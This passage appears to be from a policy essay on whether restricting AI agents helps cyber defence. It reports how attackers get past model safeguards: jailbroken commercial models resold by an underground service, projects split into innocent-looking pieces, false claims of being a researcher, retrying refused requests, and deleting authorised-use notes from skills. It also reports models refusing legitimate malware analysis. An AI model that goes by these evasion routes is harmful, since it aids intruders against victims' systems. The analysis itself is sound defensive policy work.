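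Established defences are less complete against unreported flaws, such as those Kim and colleagues' agents found in Windows. AI may help defenders more against such flaws. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by the UK AI Security Institute and the country's cyber security agency, lists strengthening systems as one way defenders can use AI. A malware-analysis agent, by contrast, usually starts work after a suspicious file has arrived.

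If Hutchins is right that established defences matter most, restricting access to agents would hinder defenders less than critics fear and protect potential victims less than supporters hope.

### What restriction can still achieve

The third premise is hard to dispute. NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, expects the release of capable open-source models to make it easier to build similar models and specialised tools, for both attack and defence. The attacker in IT Brew's account used a DeepSeek model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warns about attackers who use ARTEX and similar penetration-testing agent frameworks. In penetration testing, professionals attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The developers of such a framework can stop distributing it, but they can't delete an attacker's copy, just as ClawHub couldn't delete malicious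 skills from users' computers.

This also supports the critics' reply that attackers already have such tools. Restrictions can do little about models and frameworks that are already public, so they can only limit access to whatever closed models do better.

In the Windows test, GPT-6 Sol found six times as many flaws as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best open-weight model. Letting DeepSeek work longer didn't close the gap. It found 10 flaws in the first third of its budget, 7 in the second and 2 in the last, while GPT-6 Sol found 43 in its last third.

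But DeepSeek's results are good enough to worry about. The researchers estimated that Microsoft's bug bounty programme would pay more for the 19 flaws DeepSeek found than for the 25 Grok 4.7 found. DeepSeek's also cost a twentieth as much to find. An attacker could also start many fresh runs. Repeated runs with GPT-6 Sol kept finding new flaws, and DeepSeek might do the same, although the researchers didn't test this.

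Keeping the strongest models closed therefore probably denies attackers something useful, but only until open models catch up. Defenders benefit from the delay only if they use it to find and fix flaws. This is a good reason to give defenders early access, which can be done while keeping the models closed to everyone else.

Attackers can also get access to closed models. The attacker in IT Brew's account also used Claude Code, for example to test connections, and there were signs of OpenAI's Codex. Google describes attackers who register accounts automatically and use intermediaries to get anonymous access to premium models. An underground service called Xanthorox claimed to have its own model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Attackers would be unlikely to go to this trouble if open models served them equally well, so the restrictions seem to be a real obstacle, though far from a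 complete one.

### Where AI companies draw the line

AI companies train models to refuse some requests, and they close the accounts of people they catch misusing the models. Google's February report describes a case that involved both measures. UNC795, a group based in China, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research for its intrusions. Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create capabilities that Google prohibits, and Google later disabled the accounts and other assets it linked to the group.

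Refusals work less well when a request looks innocent. Google notes that the prompt inside the HONESTCUE malware is not malicious in itself, and that a model would be unlikely to recognise its malicious purpose without seeing the surrounding malware. An attacker can often divide a project into pieces that look like ordinary programming, and a safeguard strict enough to block every piece would also block many programmers' legitimate requests.

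Malware analysts' legitimate requests often look dangerous. They may need an agent to decode hidden commands, explain how a program steals passwords or get around its protection against debugging. If safeguards stop the agent, Zeltser advises analysts to try again, narrow the request or join their provider's programme for researchers. The advice to try again suggests that safeguards don't always respond to the same request in the same way. If so, persistent attackers can benefit too.

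The reverse engineering test by Spence and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much refusals can hinder an analyst. An analyst who relied on GPT-6 Astra, the best model, would have had to work without it on nearly a third of the program versions, partly because it refused on safety grounds. The share could be quite different for real malware, because most of the test programs did not imitate it.

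Such refusals matter most where there are too few experts to do the work themselves. If an agent refuses to analyse a file in a long backlog, the file may never be examined.

A researcher programme can reduce these refusals by checking the person as well as the request. An attacker can easily claim to be a security researcher in a prompt, as APT31 did, but it is harder to fake an employer, a verified identity and a record of published work. Companies also support selected defenders in other ways, such as the grant for the Windows experiments from OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders.

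Vetting favours people with a recognised employer over students, independent analysts and small organisations. A beginner who wants help unpacking a sample might not qualify. People would also have a reason to steal or resell accounts with fewer restrictions, so a company would need to keep monitoring how people used these accounts after approval.

Companies could reduce the burden of vetting by requiring it only for some kinds of work. An agent that searches widely used software for unknown flaws may give its user a new way into other people's computers. An agent that explains existing malware reveals much less, although the user might learn a technique from it. It would make sense to allow malware analysis more freely than the search for new flaws.

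An attacker could get around this boundary by presenting legitimate software as a suspicious file, or by having an agent examine their own malware to find out what an analyst would notice. A company could catch some attempts of the first kind by checking a file's hash and digital signature against known software, which is easier than working out a stranger's intentions. The second kind would be much harder to detect, because the request would look like an honest analyst's.

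Public skills don't have even these checks. A note restricting a skill to authorised use, like the one in the skill for stealing Windows credentials, may remind honest testers to get permission and might prompt a cautious model to ask about it. But an attacker can delete the note or claim to have permission. They can also load the skill into an open-weight model on their own computer, where there is no account for a company to close.
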